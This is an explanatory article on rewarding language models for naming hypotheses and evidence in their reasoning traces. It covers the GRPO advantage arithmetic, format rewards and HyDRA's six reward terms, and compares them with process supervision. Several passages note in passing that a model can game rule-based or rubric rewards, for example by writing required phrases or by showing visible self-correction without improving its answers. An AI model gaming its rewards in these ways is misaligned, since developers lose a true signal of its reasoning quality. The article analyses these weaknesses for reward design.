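# Rewarding Language Models for Citing Candidate Hypotheses and Evidence in Their Reasoning

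## Training a model on a score computed from its written reasoning

Rewarding a language model for citing hypotheses and evidence is a form of reinforcement learning in which part of the model's score depends on the reasoning it writes before its answer. *Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of a girl who stands on a podium with a silver medal in her hand and tears in her eyes. A model that names her emotion in one step may output "sadness", since tears and sadness often occur together in training data, without mentioning pride in the achievement, regret over the missed gold or relief that a struggle has ended. All of these fit the picture, and several may be true at once. Developers can use the reward to try to teach a model to write down at least two explanations, with the details of the scene that support each. This might improve the model's answer,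 and a reader could check which explanations appear in the text.

### Traces, policies and the advantage formula

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Many models now write out their working before the answer, often inside a marked block, and this working is called the reasoning trace. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it acts as a rule for choosing the next token. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes this in standard reinforcement learning terms: the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. Each chosen token is added to the end of the text, so training can change only the probability that the model gives to each continuation.

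In supervised training, a model learns to imitate finished examples. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own outputs, a scorer gives each one a number, and training then makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This means nobody has to write example reasoning in advance, but what the model learns depends heavily on how the outputs are scored.

Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced a widely used method of this kind, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of G outputs. Each output receives a reward r, and its advantage A measures how far that reward lies above or below the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

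$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ is the mean of the group's G rewards and σ is their standard deviation.

Suppose a model writes four outputs to one question and only the first is right. The scorer gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25. The squared differences from the mean are 0.5625 for the right output and 0.0625 for each wrong one. Their average is 0.1875, so the standard deviation is the square root of 0.1875, or about 0.433. Dividing each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives the right output an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong output an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the first output and lowers the probability of those in the other three, in proportion to these advantages. Most versions also limit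 the size of each change and penalise the policy for diverging from a reference copy of the model.

A correct output gets a larger advantage when fewer outputs in its group are correct. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) writes these advantages in terms of q, the fraction of correct outputs in the group, and the formula for a correct output reduces to the square root of (1 − q)/q. If three of four outputs are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73.

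If all four outputs are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. The training procedure in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong output. Larger groups are more likely to contain both, and *DeepSeekMath* reports using 64 outputs per question. If a reward has several parts, any part that is the same for every output in the group cancels out when the mean is subtracted, so only differences within the group can change the policy.

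### What a reward depends on, and who computes it

Two questions help to place any reward of this kind. What does the score depend on? And who, or what, does the scoring?

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. GRPO gives every token of an output the same advantage under such a reward, so a false step in the first output of the example above would also receive +1.73 if the final answer were still correct. Process supervision scores the content of the intermediate steps. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version in which a scorer gives a reward at the end of each step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later ones. A low reward for the fourth step therefore lowers the advantage of every token in the first four steps, but not of those in the fifth.

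A reward can also depend on the trace's form, meaning whether it has certain parts or features. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training of a reasoning model of the same name, which tended to mix English and Chinese in its traces. The developers added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. This slightly reduced performance, but they kept the reward because people found the traces easier to read. Finally, a reward can depend on a trace's links to outside sources, such as whether a passage it cites appears in the documents supplied with the question.

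Some rewards are hard to classify as scoring either form or content. *SciGen-Verifier* (2026) describes a model that checks scientific images. Each question has its own list of checkpoints, such as whether a curve passes through the origin, and part of the reward is the share of these that the trace explicitly mentions. The checkpoints concern the science of the image, but a trace can mention one and still get it wrong. Training also rewards a correct final judgement.

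The simplest scorer is a fixed rule, which produces a rule-based reward. A program compares the answer with a known solution, runs the model's code against test cases, or searches the trace for a required string. A trained reward model is a network that learns from examples of good and bad outputs to predict scores for new ones. DeepSeek-AI used rules for mathematics, code and logic, and reward models for general requests, where no solution exists to compare with. It trained one reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers and another for safety on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

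A judge model is a separate language model that scores an output against written criteria, usually called a rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the judge assesses each criterion and a formula combines the results into one number. This makes it possible to score tasks where answers are not simply right or wrong, but the scores depend heavily on the quality of the judge. According to *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model can raise a single score for a whole response through visible effort, such as correcting and re-checking itself, without improving the answer. The paper proposes having the judge tie each rubric item to the step it concerns.

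Pan and colleagues rate rule-based rewards as easy to compute, easy to audit and hard to exploit, but say they give little feedback on intermediate steps. That rating fits rules that compare an answer with a known solution. A rule that checks the trace for a phrase is as easy to compute and audit, but it is easier to exploit because the model can write the phrase without doing what it describes.

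Developers can combine scorers and decide separately what each one receives. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that predicts what an environment will return after an agent acts in it. A judge rates each prediction on five criteria, a rule checks some of the predictions for correctness, and the reward weights the two at nine to one. The developers give the judge only the prediction, not the reasoning trace, so that self-praise in the trace cannot raise the score.

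### The format reward

Reward shaping means adding extra terms to the main reward to guide learning (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*). *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains that arbitrary extra terms can lead the learner to behaviour that is best for the shaped reward but worse for the original task. However, Ng and colleagues proved that terms of one particular form leave the best policy unchanged.

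The simplest extra term that depends on a trace's form is the format reward, which *DeepSeek-R1* popularised in January 2025. The prompt instructs the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. A rule checks for the reasoning tags, and the developers add the resulting score, with equal weight, to the reward for a correct answer. The rule ignores the text between the tags, so nonsense gets the same format score as a proof. The tags separate the reasoning from the answer and make the trace easier to inspect. DeepSeek-AI deliberately required nothing else of the reasoning in this first experiment, partly out of concern that a policy would learn to exploit a model that scored its steps.

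A small example shows how such a term behaves. Yin, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs*, trained models on multiple-choice questions drawn from a forum on gene editing. An output earned 1 point for a marked explanation followed by a marked answer, and 2 points for the right option. The groups held four outputs, so the GRPO formula gives the following advantages for three possible groups:

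| Group of four outputs | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong, two with the correct format | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| One right with the correct format, one wrong with it, two wrong without it | 3, 1, 0, 0 | +1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82 |
| One right, all four with the correct format | 3, 1, 1, 1 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

When every answer in a group is wrong, only format separates the rewards, so the update reinforces two wrong outputs because they have the tags. When every output has the tags, the format point cancels out and the advantages match those of a reward for the answer alone. A format reward therefore acts mostly early in training, and its effect fades once the model uses the tags consistently. The same is true of more ambitious rewards on form, such as a fixed bonus for naming two hypotheses. This bonus changes the policy only while some outputs in a group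 name two hypotheses and others do not, and it has the most influence on questions where all the answers receive the same score.

A model can follow the required format and answer correctly but still reason badly. Yin and colleagues examined ten questions that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Some explanations had become better organised and more logical, but others were still flawed or merely asserted that the chosen option was best. There is also a case against asking for tags at all. *Reasoning Curriculum* rewarded only correct answers, on the grounds that format rewards can limit the variety of outputs a model tries.

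### Abduction

The form that matters most for the tearful medallist is a list of rival explanations followed by a choice. It comes from the study of abduction, which in current usage means inference to the best explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives an example. You come into the kitchen in the morning, find a used plate, breadcrumbs and an empty milk carton, and conclude that a housemate had a midnight snack. A burglar might have stopped to eat, but that explanation seems contrived. You accept the first explanation because it fits the scene better than its rivals, although neither logic nor statistics compels it. A new fact, such as a broken window, could overturn it.

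Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who coined the term "abduction", used it for an earlier stage of inquiry, the forming of hypotheses. His schema has two premises: someone observes a surprising fact, and the fact would be a matter of course if a certain hypothesis were true. The conclusion is that there is reason to suspect the hypothesis is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* recounts Harry Frankfurt's 1958 objection that new ideas cannot arise this way, because the hypothesis already appears in the second premise, so somebody must have thought of it beforehand.

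Later philosophers put more emphasis on comparing hypotheses. Gilbert Harman argued in 1965 that we accept a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than any competitor, and Peter Lipton divided the process into producing a limited set of candidates and choosing among them. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) adopts this division for research on language models. In its definition, a reasoner generates candidate hypotheses for an observation and then selects the best, perhaps by simplicity, consistency, predictive power or fit with background knowledge.

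Selection can be no better than the list it works from. Bas van Fraassen's well-known complaint is that the winner may be only "the best of a bad lot". If "sadness" is the sole candidate for the girl on the podium, careful comparison has nothing to compare, and a second candidate helps only if it is a serious one. Selection brings a difficulty of its own for anyone who designs a reward, because philosophers have no settled account of what makes one explanation better than another. A string-matching rule certainly cannot measure it. Such a rule can establish that a trace lists two hypotheses, attaches evidence to them and names a winner, which leaves open whether any weighing took place. Researchers have responded in four ways:

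- Liu and colleagues, who trained an emotion-recognition model called HyDRA, pay for the visible structure itself, including a hypothesis-citation reward for traces that refer by name to their candidate hypotheses and to the one selected.
- Advocates of process supervision want a scorer to judge whether each step of the reasoning is sound, however the trace labels it.
- Researchers who train models to answer questions from retrieved documents pay for citations that a scorer can check against a text the model did not write.
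- DeepSeek-AI and others score the answer, ask for little more than the tags, and leave the model free to reason in whatever way produces right answers.

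## The case for rewarding reasoning that names its hypotheses and evidence

Liu and colleagues built HyDRA on the claim that models misread ambiguous scenes because they tend to commit early to whichever interpretation dominated their training data and leave the rest of the evidence unused. The risk is greatest when signals conflict. In one clip they discuss, a person keeps a calm, focused face while the voice and the words suggest distress. R1-Omni, an earlier emotion-recognition model, relied on the face. HyDRA wrote down competing explanations, gave more weight to the voice and answered "genuine anxiety", which matched the human label.

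A model's background knowledge helps it imagine what might explain a scene. Liu and colleagues think the mistake is to accept the first idea as the answer, so making the model generate less, as developers often do in response to unsupported output, doesn't address the problem. They want the model to write several possible explanations and then use the observed evidence to choose between them.

Researchers in other fields describe the same habit. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), on software faults in autonomous heavy vehicles, notes that AI agents tend to stop at the first explanation that fits. *MedEvo* (2026) lists five errors that a model can make when several diseases could explain a patient's symptoms. The model may leave out a plausible disease, list alternatives without comparing them, settle on a diagnosis before considering the evidence against it, rank the candidates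 wrongly, or exclude one on weak grounds. Requiring the model to list and compare alternatives before it answers mainly addresses the first three errors. Avoiding the last two depends on judgement, which a required format cannot supply.

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng et al., 2026) measured how often models answer too soon. It used simulated tasks in which an agent gathers clues about something hidden and the simulator can calculate at every step whether the clues are sufficient. On one benchmark, untrained models gave between 64% and 97% of their answers before they had enough evidence, which supports the claim that models commit early. However, the figures were similar when the models wrote down which answers were still possible before each action. Supporters of HyDRA's approach can reply that a model has to learn to use such a list, and that training is meant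 to teach this.

An outcome reward may not teach this. If most tearful people in the training clips are sad, a model that ignores everything except tears will usually score well, and training will reinforce that shortcut. Writing out alternatives could plausibly help, because once the model has written a second explanation, that text becomes part of the input for its answer. The explanation can affect the answer only if it comes before the answer, which is why HyDRA's format puts the hypotheses at the start.

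### Propose, verify, decide

HyDRA's output has three parts in a fixed order. In the hypotheses block, the model proposes explanations in JSON, a text format that programs can read. Each entry contains an assumption about the situation and the observations that support it. Together, these observations form the model's self-declared evidence, which it cites later. HyDRA normally proposes two hypotheses, the number that worked best in the developers' tests.

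The think block then compares the hypotheses under three headings. "Common" covers cues that the hypotheses share, "Differences" covers cues that favour one over another, and "Decision" gives the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. The answer block contains one or more emotion words, which can be any words because the task has no fixed list.

Liu and colleagues express the goal as a formula in which each hypothesis has two scores, one for how well it fits the observations and one for how well it fits the emotion labels. The formula multiplies the two scores for each hypothesis and adds up the results, and the model should choose the emotions with the highest total. HyDRA never calculates these scores when it answers. The developers expect training to approximate them, using a reward for accurate evidence in place of the first score and a reward for correct emotions in place of the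 second.

*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* describes a system that imposes a stricter version of this format without a reward. Each analysis must state a falsifiable claim and include at least one entry for counterevidence, even if the entry only records that the analyst found none. HyDRA's "Differences" heading has room for counterevidence but does not require it.

### Cold-start data written with the answers in view

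HyDRA starts from HumanOmni, a model with half a billion parameters that takes in video, sound and text. The developers first gave it a cold start, a short round of supervised training on example traces. Other language models wrote the examples in three steps:

1. A DeepSeek chat model turned written descriptions of each clip into a structured list of observations.
2. A DeepSeek reasoning model received this list together with the correct emotion labels. It wrote one to three hypotheses and a comparison under the three headings. The prompt told it to cite specific evidence, to refer to the hypotheses by name and not to quote the labels directly.
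3. A program limited each hypothesis to five pieces of evidence and inserted the correct labels as the answer.

The reasoning model therefore had the answer before it compared the hypotheses, so it could choose rivals that were easy to dismiss or stress the cues that pointed to the known label. A model that imitates such traces learns how to lay out a comparison, but not necessarily how to reach a conclusion by comparing. It has to learn that mainly during reinforcement learning, where it must produce the answer itself.

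Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) filtered their cold-start examples more strictly than HyDRA's were filtered. In *Hint-Guided Diversified Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning*, they trained models to solve mathematics problems by outlining several solutions, selecting one and working it through. A larger model wrote the examples, as one did for HyDRA, and the team discarded any with a wrong final answer. They then gave each outline to a small model as a hint and had it try the problem several times. They kept an example only if the selected outline was the one that most often led the small model to the right answer. This tests whether the selection was good, which none of the three steps behind HyDRA's examples does.

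For reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues used another 12,000 clips and sampled eight outputs for each. They prepared only the observation lists for these clips, because the reward compares the model's evidence with those lists.

### The six reward terms

The total reward is a weighted sum of six terms:

$$R = 4\,r_{\text{acc}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{fmt}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{think}} + 1\,r_{\text{cite}} + 2\,r_{\text{evid}} + 2\,r_{\text{sem}}$$

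Each term is meant to lie between 0 and 1 before weighting, so a perfect output earns 10 points. The developers chose the weights by trying a coarse range of values on a validation set.

**Accuracy** has the largest weight and is meant to keep training focused on the right emotions. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted words that are correct with the share of correct words that the model found. A strict comparison would treat "joyful" and "cheerful" as different answers, so the rule first maps synonyms to one word. It then groups the words with five emotion wheels, which are diagrams that place specific emotions under broader ones, and averages the F1 scores from the five wheels:

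$$r_{\text{acc}} = \frac{L}{L_{\text{pre}}} \cdot \frac{1}{5}\sum_{w=1}^{5} \text{F1}_w$$

L is the number of emotion words in the human labels, and L_pre is the number in the model's answer. The fraction discourages the model from listing many emotions just to get some right. As printed, it exceeds 1 when the model gives fewer words than the labels do, and the paper mentions no cap.

The **format** reward gives credit for putting the three parts in the correct order, and partial credit if a program can read the JSON. The **presence of the three blocks** reward is 1 if the common, differences and decision sections all contain text, and 0 otherwise. This reward is meant to make the model compare its hypotheses instead of defending a single one.

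**Hypothesis citation** is the term that pays directly for naming explanations:

$$r_{\text{cite}} = \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[H_k \in \text{common}] + \beta\,\mathbb{1}[H_k \in \text{differences}] + \gamma\,\mathbb{1}[H^* \in \text{decision}]$$

Each indicator 𝟙 equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The first two conditions require the common and differences sections to refer to the candidate hypotheses, and the third requires the decision section to refer to the selected one. Liu and colleagues give no values for the coefficients α, β and γ, so nobody can reproduce this term exactly from the paper. The formula also does not specify whether a section must mention every candidate or only one. The term is meant to make the model compare the explanations it proposed earlier, rather than list two and then discuss neither.

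**Evidence consistency** measures whether the think block relies on evidence the model has already declared. It is meant to stop the model from introducing convenient new evidence halfway through the comparison. The score is the share of citations, marked by square brackets, that match the declared evidence, and an output with no citations gets 0. The matching rule lowercases the text, removes punctuation and looks for the citation as a substring of the declared evidence. In unclear cases, it accepts a Levenshtein similarity (based on how many single-character changes turn one string into the other) of at least 0.85. If the model has declared a "shaking voice", the misspelling "shakng voice" passes with a similarity of about 0.92, but "trembling voice" scores only 0.6 and fails, even though it means the same.

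**Semantic grounding** compares the declared evidence with cues that people have checked for each clip. A small embedding model converts each description into a vector, a list of numbers that is close to the vectors of texts with similar meanings. Each description is then scored by its similarity to the closest human-checked cue. A similarity of 0.7 or more earns 1, a similarity from 0.5 up to 0.7 earns 0.5, and anything lower earns 0. The final score is the average over all descriptions. Liu and colleagues use these steps instead of the raw similarity to keep training stable. The term is meant to make the model describe what is in the clip, although it checks the descriptions against written cues and not the video itself.

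Accuracy and semantic grounding, which are worth six of the ten points, depend on information from people. A program can award the other four from the model's text, without any information about the clip.

### A trace scored by hand

The following invented trace shows how the terms add up. It describes the girl on the podium.

A model's reasoning about a medalist's emotions could name two hypotheses. The first is that she is sad because she lost the final, and the evidence is the tears in her eyes and her shaking voice. The second is that she is proud of her medal but disappointed to miss the gold, and the evidence is that she holds the medal up to the crowd and smiles at her coach. Both hypotheses fit the tears. The first explains her shaking voice, but only the second explains why she holds up the medal. The model decides that mixed feelings are more likely because she glances at the winner,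 and it answers "proud, sad."

Scoring it requires some assumptions:

- The human labels are "proud" and "disappointed".
- "Sad" and "disappointed" belong to the same group on three of the five emotion wheels and to different groups on the other two.
- The three citation coefficients are one third each.
- The similarities between the four pieces of evidence and the closest human-checked cues are 0.91, 0.64, 0.78 and 0.31, in the order in which the trace lists them.

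| Term | Calculation | Score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | F1 is 1 on three wheels and 0.5 on two; two words predicted, two in the labels | 0.80 | 4 | 3.20 |
| Format | Correct order, readable JSON | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Three blocks | All contain text | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Hypothesis citation | Named in the common and differences sections, not in the decision | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
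| Evidence consistency | Three of four citations match | 0.75 | 2 | 1.50 |
| Semantic grounding | Average of 1, 0.5, 1 and 0 | 0.63 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Total | | | | 7.62 |

The trace loses a third of a point on citation because the decision describes the chosen explanation without using its label. A reader can tell that "mixed feelings" refers to H2, but a rule that searches for the label would miss it. Writing "H2" there would gain the model as much as raising its accuracy score by about 0.08. The trace also loses half a point for the glance at the winner because the model did not declare it beforehand, even if the glance appears in the clip.

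With a completely wrong answer, the same trace would still earn 4.42 points. HyDRA adds its reward terms together, and none of them depends on a correct answer, so a well-organised trace always earns something. Supporters can argue that a model should get credit for a careful comparison even when the scene misleads it. But the update may also reinforce wrong answers that come with tidy reasoning.

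### What the citation term does within a group

GRPO compares each output only with the others in its group, so the effect of the citation term depends on how many outputs in the group cite. Suppose four outputs each earn a reward of b from the other terms, and two also earn a citation bonus of w. The rewards are b + w, b + w, b and b, with a mean of b + w/2 and a standard deviation of w/2. The advantages are therefore +1, +1, −1 and −1 for any positive w, so a weight of 0.01 has the same effect as a weight of 100, apart from the influence of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

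As with correct answers, the advantage is larger when citing is rare. If only one of HyDRA's eight outputs cites and all else is equal, that output gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. Once all the outputs cite in full, the term gives no signal, even if the hypotheses are poor or the comparison between them is empty.

The weight matters when outputs also differ in other ways. The next example assumes that a full citation score is 1 and that four outputs differ only in accuracy and citation:

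| Accuracy score | Cites its hypotheses | Advantage with citation weight 1 | Advantage with citation weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Yes | +1.38 | +1.41 |
| 0.8 | No | +0.32 | −0.16 |
| 0.4 | Yes | −0.32 | +0.16 |
| 0.4 | No | −1.38 | −1.41 |

With HyDRA's citation weight of 1, training favours the more accurate output that does not cite over the less accurate one that does. A weight of 2 would reverse that preference. The threshold in this group is 1.6, because the accuracy gap of 0.4 is worth 1.6 points. At HyDRA's actual weights, a full citation score can outweigh an accuracy gap of up to 0.25.

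The cold-start examples already refer to their hypotheses by name, so many outputs probably earn the citation bonus from the first step of reinforcement learning. If so, the bonus mainly corrects occasional failures to cite. Evidence consistency and semantic grounding are averages over several items, so they can still distinguish outputs after every trace has the right layout.

HyDRA gives every token in an output the same advantage, so a bonus for citing also makes the words of the answer more likely, whether or not the answer is right. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectOmni*, avoided this in another emotion-recognition model by applying their rewards for reasoning only to the tokens of the context description and the reasoning.

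### Other rules that pay for visible reasoning

A much cruder rule appears in the appendix of Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026), in *CLR-voyance*, who trained models to support decisions about hospital patients. Their main reward comes from a judge model with a separate rubric for each case. They also tried an optional reward that counts step markers in the reasoning, such as "Step 1:", numbered items, bullet points and transition words:

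$$r_{\text{steps}} = \min(1, k/3)$$

Here k is the number of markers. One marker earns a third of a point, and three or more earn the full point. Nagar and colleagues found the reward useful for a model with 1.5 billion parameters but not for one with 8 billion. They combined it with a repetition penalty to stabilise the smaller model's early training.

HyDRA's citation term is stricter than the step reward. A numbered list supporting a single diagnosis would earn the full step reward, while a HyDRA trace has to refer back to hypotheses it has already stated. Both rules stop providing a signal once every output in a group earns the maximum. The step reward may reach that point sooner with a larger model that already writes in steps. This would fit the difference Nagar and colleagues observed, although they do not offer this explanation.

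*ORACL* (Bai, Islam and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to find the causes of faults in cloud software and uses a rule to check that its output has the required parts. The model writes hypotheses, a list of possible causes, a prediction of what would happen if the system had different resources, and finally the root cause, each in its own tags. It loses points in proportion to the share of checks it fails, for example when a part is empty, tags are in the wrong order or one part sits inside another. This resembles HyDRA's reward for having all three blocks, but no rule checks whether the root cause comes from the earlier list. The reward for correctness penalises a missed cause more heavily than a false alarm, which encourages the model to keep several causes in play.

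Cao and colleagues come closer to rewarding named alternatives. Their rule pays 0.1 points if the output has the required tags, lists between one and five candidate solutions and selects exactly one. A correct answer earns 1 point. Two further rewards deal with the candidates themselves:

- A diversity reward pays for candidates whose vectors differ from one another, but only if the final answer is correct. Its weight rises gradually during training, so that the model learns to solve problems before it learns to vary its approach.
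- A reliability reward looks at how confident the model was, on average, in the tokens of each candidate. Selecting the most confident candidate earns 1, selecting the second earns 1/2, and so on. The developers multiply this by the share of correct answers in the group.

The diversity reward addresses a gap in HyDRA's citation term, which gives two near-identical hypotheses the same reward as two competing ones. When every answer in a group is wrong, both extra rewards are zero and the outputs differ only in their format reward, so that reward's small size no longer limits its effect.

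*Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) also rewards traces for naming particular concepts. It uses a knowledge graph, a network of concepts linked by known relations, in which each question has a correct path. The reward depends on the share of concepts on that path that the trace mentions. The trace must mention at least two of them, repetitive text earns less, and a wrong answer earns nothing. This gated reward would withhold the points that HyDRA gives for a well-organised wrong answer. However, the concepts are steps towards one correct answer, and the model does not have to consider rivals to it.

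In medical diagnosis, a list of candidates can itself be the answer. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, trained a model to list possible diseases, request tests and then narrow the list. If the true disease is in position i of a list of n diseases, the model earns

$$r = \frac{e^{-i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-j/\tau}}$$

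and if the list omits the disease, the model earns nothing. The setting τ controls how quickly the reward falls with each position. Hua and colleagues set it to 0.8 before the test results arrive and to 1.5 afterwards. A list that contains only the true disease earns 1 in both cases. If the model adds two others below it, the reward falls to 0.73 before the tests and to 0.56 after them, so extra candidates cost less early on.

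However, this formula never makes it worthwhile to name a second disease. The rewards for the positions in a list add up to 1, so the expected reward is a weighted average of the diseases' probabilities. That average cannot exceed the highest probability, so naming only the most likely disease always does at least as well. Hua and colleagues add a bonus of 0.1 when the requested tests can distinguish between the listed diseases, which may supply the missing incentive. If the model assigns one disease a 50% chance and another 30%, listing both before the tests lowers the expected reward by about 0.04, which is less than the bonus.

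Sin and colleagues tested a reward that can tell whether a list of alternatives is the right one. In one of their tasks, an object is under one of four cups, and the agent has already lifted the first and third without finding it. Before its next action it writes down where the object could still be. The simulator knows that cups 2 and 4 remain possible, and the reward is higher the closer the list comes to this:

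| Cups the agent lists as possible | Reward for the list |
|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | −0.07 |
| All four | −2.64 |
| 4 only | −9.92 |

An agent that names only cup 4 gets the worst score even if the object turns out to be there, because the evidence did not justify ruling out cup 2. HyDRA's citation term cannot detect this error because it checks only that the model refers to its own list. But Sin and colleagues could calculate the right list because their simulator can go through every possible answer. Nobody can do this for the reasons someone might cry on a podium. Sin and colleagues' main method scores only the agent's next action, not its list. This covers both whether to keep looking or answer and which step to take, and they found that it was enough.

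### Why use fixed rules when a judge could read the comparison?

Developers who want a model to weigh alternatives often use another model to check whether it does. In *MIND* (2026), a paper on psychiatric consultations, a judge model scores each reasoning trace from 0 to 2 on whether it weighs competing hypotheses and identifies unresolved diagnostic criteria. The judge also scores how the trace organises the symptoms and how well it justifies the next action.

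Two papers on geolocation, the task of inferring where a photograph was taken, use trained models to check evidence. *Recognition through Reasoning* (2025) describes a reward model that penalises reasoning for mentioning things that are not in the image. *HoloGeo* (2026) uses a larger vision-language model to check the reasoning in three stages, including whether the description of each marked region matches what is there. The reward is the probability this model assigns to "yes, the reasoning is valid", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Both papers check the evidence against the image, while HyDRA's rules compare it with other text.

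Fixed rules have practical advantages over these methods. Hua and colleagues needed a second language model to decide whether a listed disease matched the true one, and that model used four of their eight graphics processors throughout training. HyDRA's rules need only string matching and a small embedding model. A developer can also work out exactly why a trace lost half a point, as in the example above.

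Wang and colleagues report that a judge that scores each output on its own tends to give similar marks to reasoning of different quality. Under GRPO, identical marks cancel out just as identical citation bonuses do. Wang and colleagues therefore have the judge compare all the outputs in a group before it scores them from 1 to 10. The criteria are attention to facial expressions, body movements and interactions between people, and a clear account of how emotions change over time.

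## The case for judging what the reasoning steps say

Suppose two traces about the girl on the podium both choose H2, pride mixed with disappointment. One bases the choice on the claim that only H2 explains why she holds up the medal. The other bases it on the claim that only H2 explains her tears, which is wrong because sadness explains them too. Both traces mention the two hypotheses under "Differences" and H2 under "Decision", so HyDRA's citation term gives them the same score. An outcome reward does too, because the answers match. Supporters of process supervision want a scorer to distinguish these traces, so it has to assess the claims in the steps.

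### Step labels in mathematics

Process supervision of language models began with mathematics, where a person can mark each line of working as right or wrong. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared it with outcome supervision on school-level problems. The two methods led to similar numbers of wrong answers, and outcome supervision needed fewer labels. But to keep faulty steps behind correct answers rare, the team needed either human labels on steps or a reward model that imitated them. In their best results, the rate of faulty reasoning behind correct answers fell from 14.0% in earlier work to 3.4%, and the rate of wrong answers fell from 16.8% to 12.7%.

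In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels on steps in solutions to harder, competition-style problems. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on final answers only. Each model picked the best of 1,860 attempts at each test problem. The step-level model picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, and the final-answer model did so 72.4% of the time. The reward models only chose among finished solutions and were not used to train the policy.

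Human labels are expensive, so later researchers looked for substitutes. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) has a model continue a solution several times from a given step and rates the step by whether the continuations reach the right answer. Li, Sun and Zhao (2026) point out in *StructReward* that these labels depend on which model writes the continuations. A strong model can recover from a bad step and reach the right answer, which gives the step a good rating.

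Reasoning steps are harder to judge in ordinary prose than in mathematics. Pham, Le and Luu (2026) note in *GRACE* that errors in textual reasoning concern meaning, so arithmetic rules cannot catch them, and that reward models trained on formal subjects transfer poorly. For example, a calculation cannot show that someone's tears are equally consistent with sadness and disappointed pride.

### Criteria for whole traces

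Step-level scoring also requires dividing the trace into steps. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*, object that developers often have to train this division separately for each kind of task, and that a scorer can rate every step highly and still miss an error that arises between steps. They instead score the whole trace for confidence (the probability the model assigned to its own words), relevance to the question and answer, and coherence. In one test, they sampled several outputs per question from Llama-3.1-8B and kept the one with the highest-scoring trace. Its answer was correct 78.6% of the time, against 67.2% for a random choice. Coherence alone did just as well, and confidence alone did slightly worse than a random choice. The coherence score came from a separate reward model with 70 billion parameters, so the result mostly shows the value of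 having a large model read the trace.

Fixed criteria such as these stop affecting training once every output meets them. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has the policy write new criteria during training, such as avoiding tangents. A second, frozen model checks each trace against them. A criterion counts only if some traces meet it and others do not, and if meeting it has a correlation above 0.2 with a correct answer. For example, if two of four answers are right, a criterion met only by the traces behind those two has a correlation of 1 and counts, while a criterion met by one right and one wrong trace has a correlation of 0 and does not. The policy also earns a reward for the share of its criteria that pass this test.

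On mathematics problems, this method generally did better than rewarding answers alone. The filter is attractive for a hypothesis reward because "weighs at least two explanations" would earn points only on questions where doing so accompanies right answers. But the filter also makes the judgement of reasoning depend on the outcome. If assuming that tearful people are sad usually gives the right label, a criterion that favours this shortcut could pass the filter. When all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, no criterion can correlate with correctness, so the method adds nothing in the groups where the outcome reward also gives no signal.

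### A reward for explaining the evidence

Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, applied process rewards to abduction itself. They trained models both to generate hypotheses and to select among them. The reward is the average of three scores:

$$R = \frac{r_{\text{cor}} + r_{\text{cov}} + r_{\text{dir}}}{3}$$

- **Correctness** is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program checks the answer without looking at the trace.
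- **Coverage** is the share of the details in the question that the trace explains. A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, lists the details and marks each one according to whether the trace says how or why the chosen hypothesis connects to it.
- **Direction** is 1 if the trace reasons from the evidence to an explanation, 0 if it assumes an explanation and reasons back to the evidence, and 0.5 if it mixes the two. The same judge decides.

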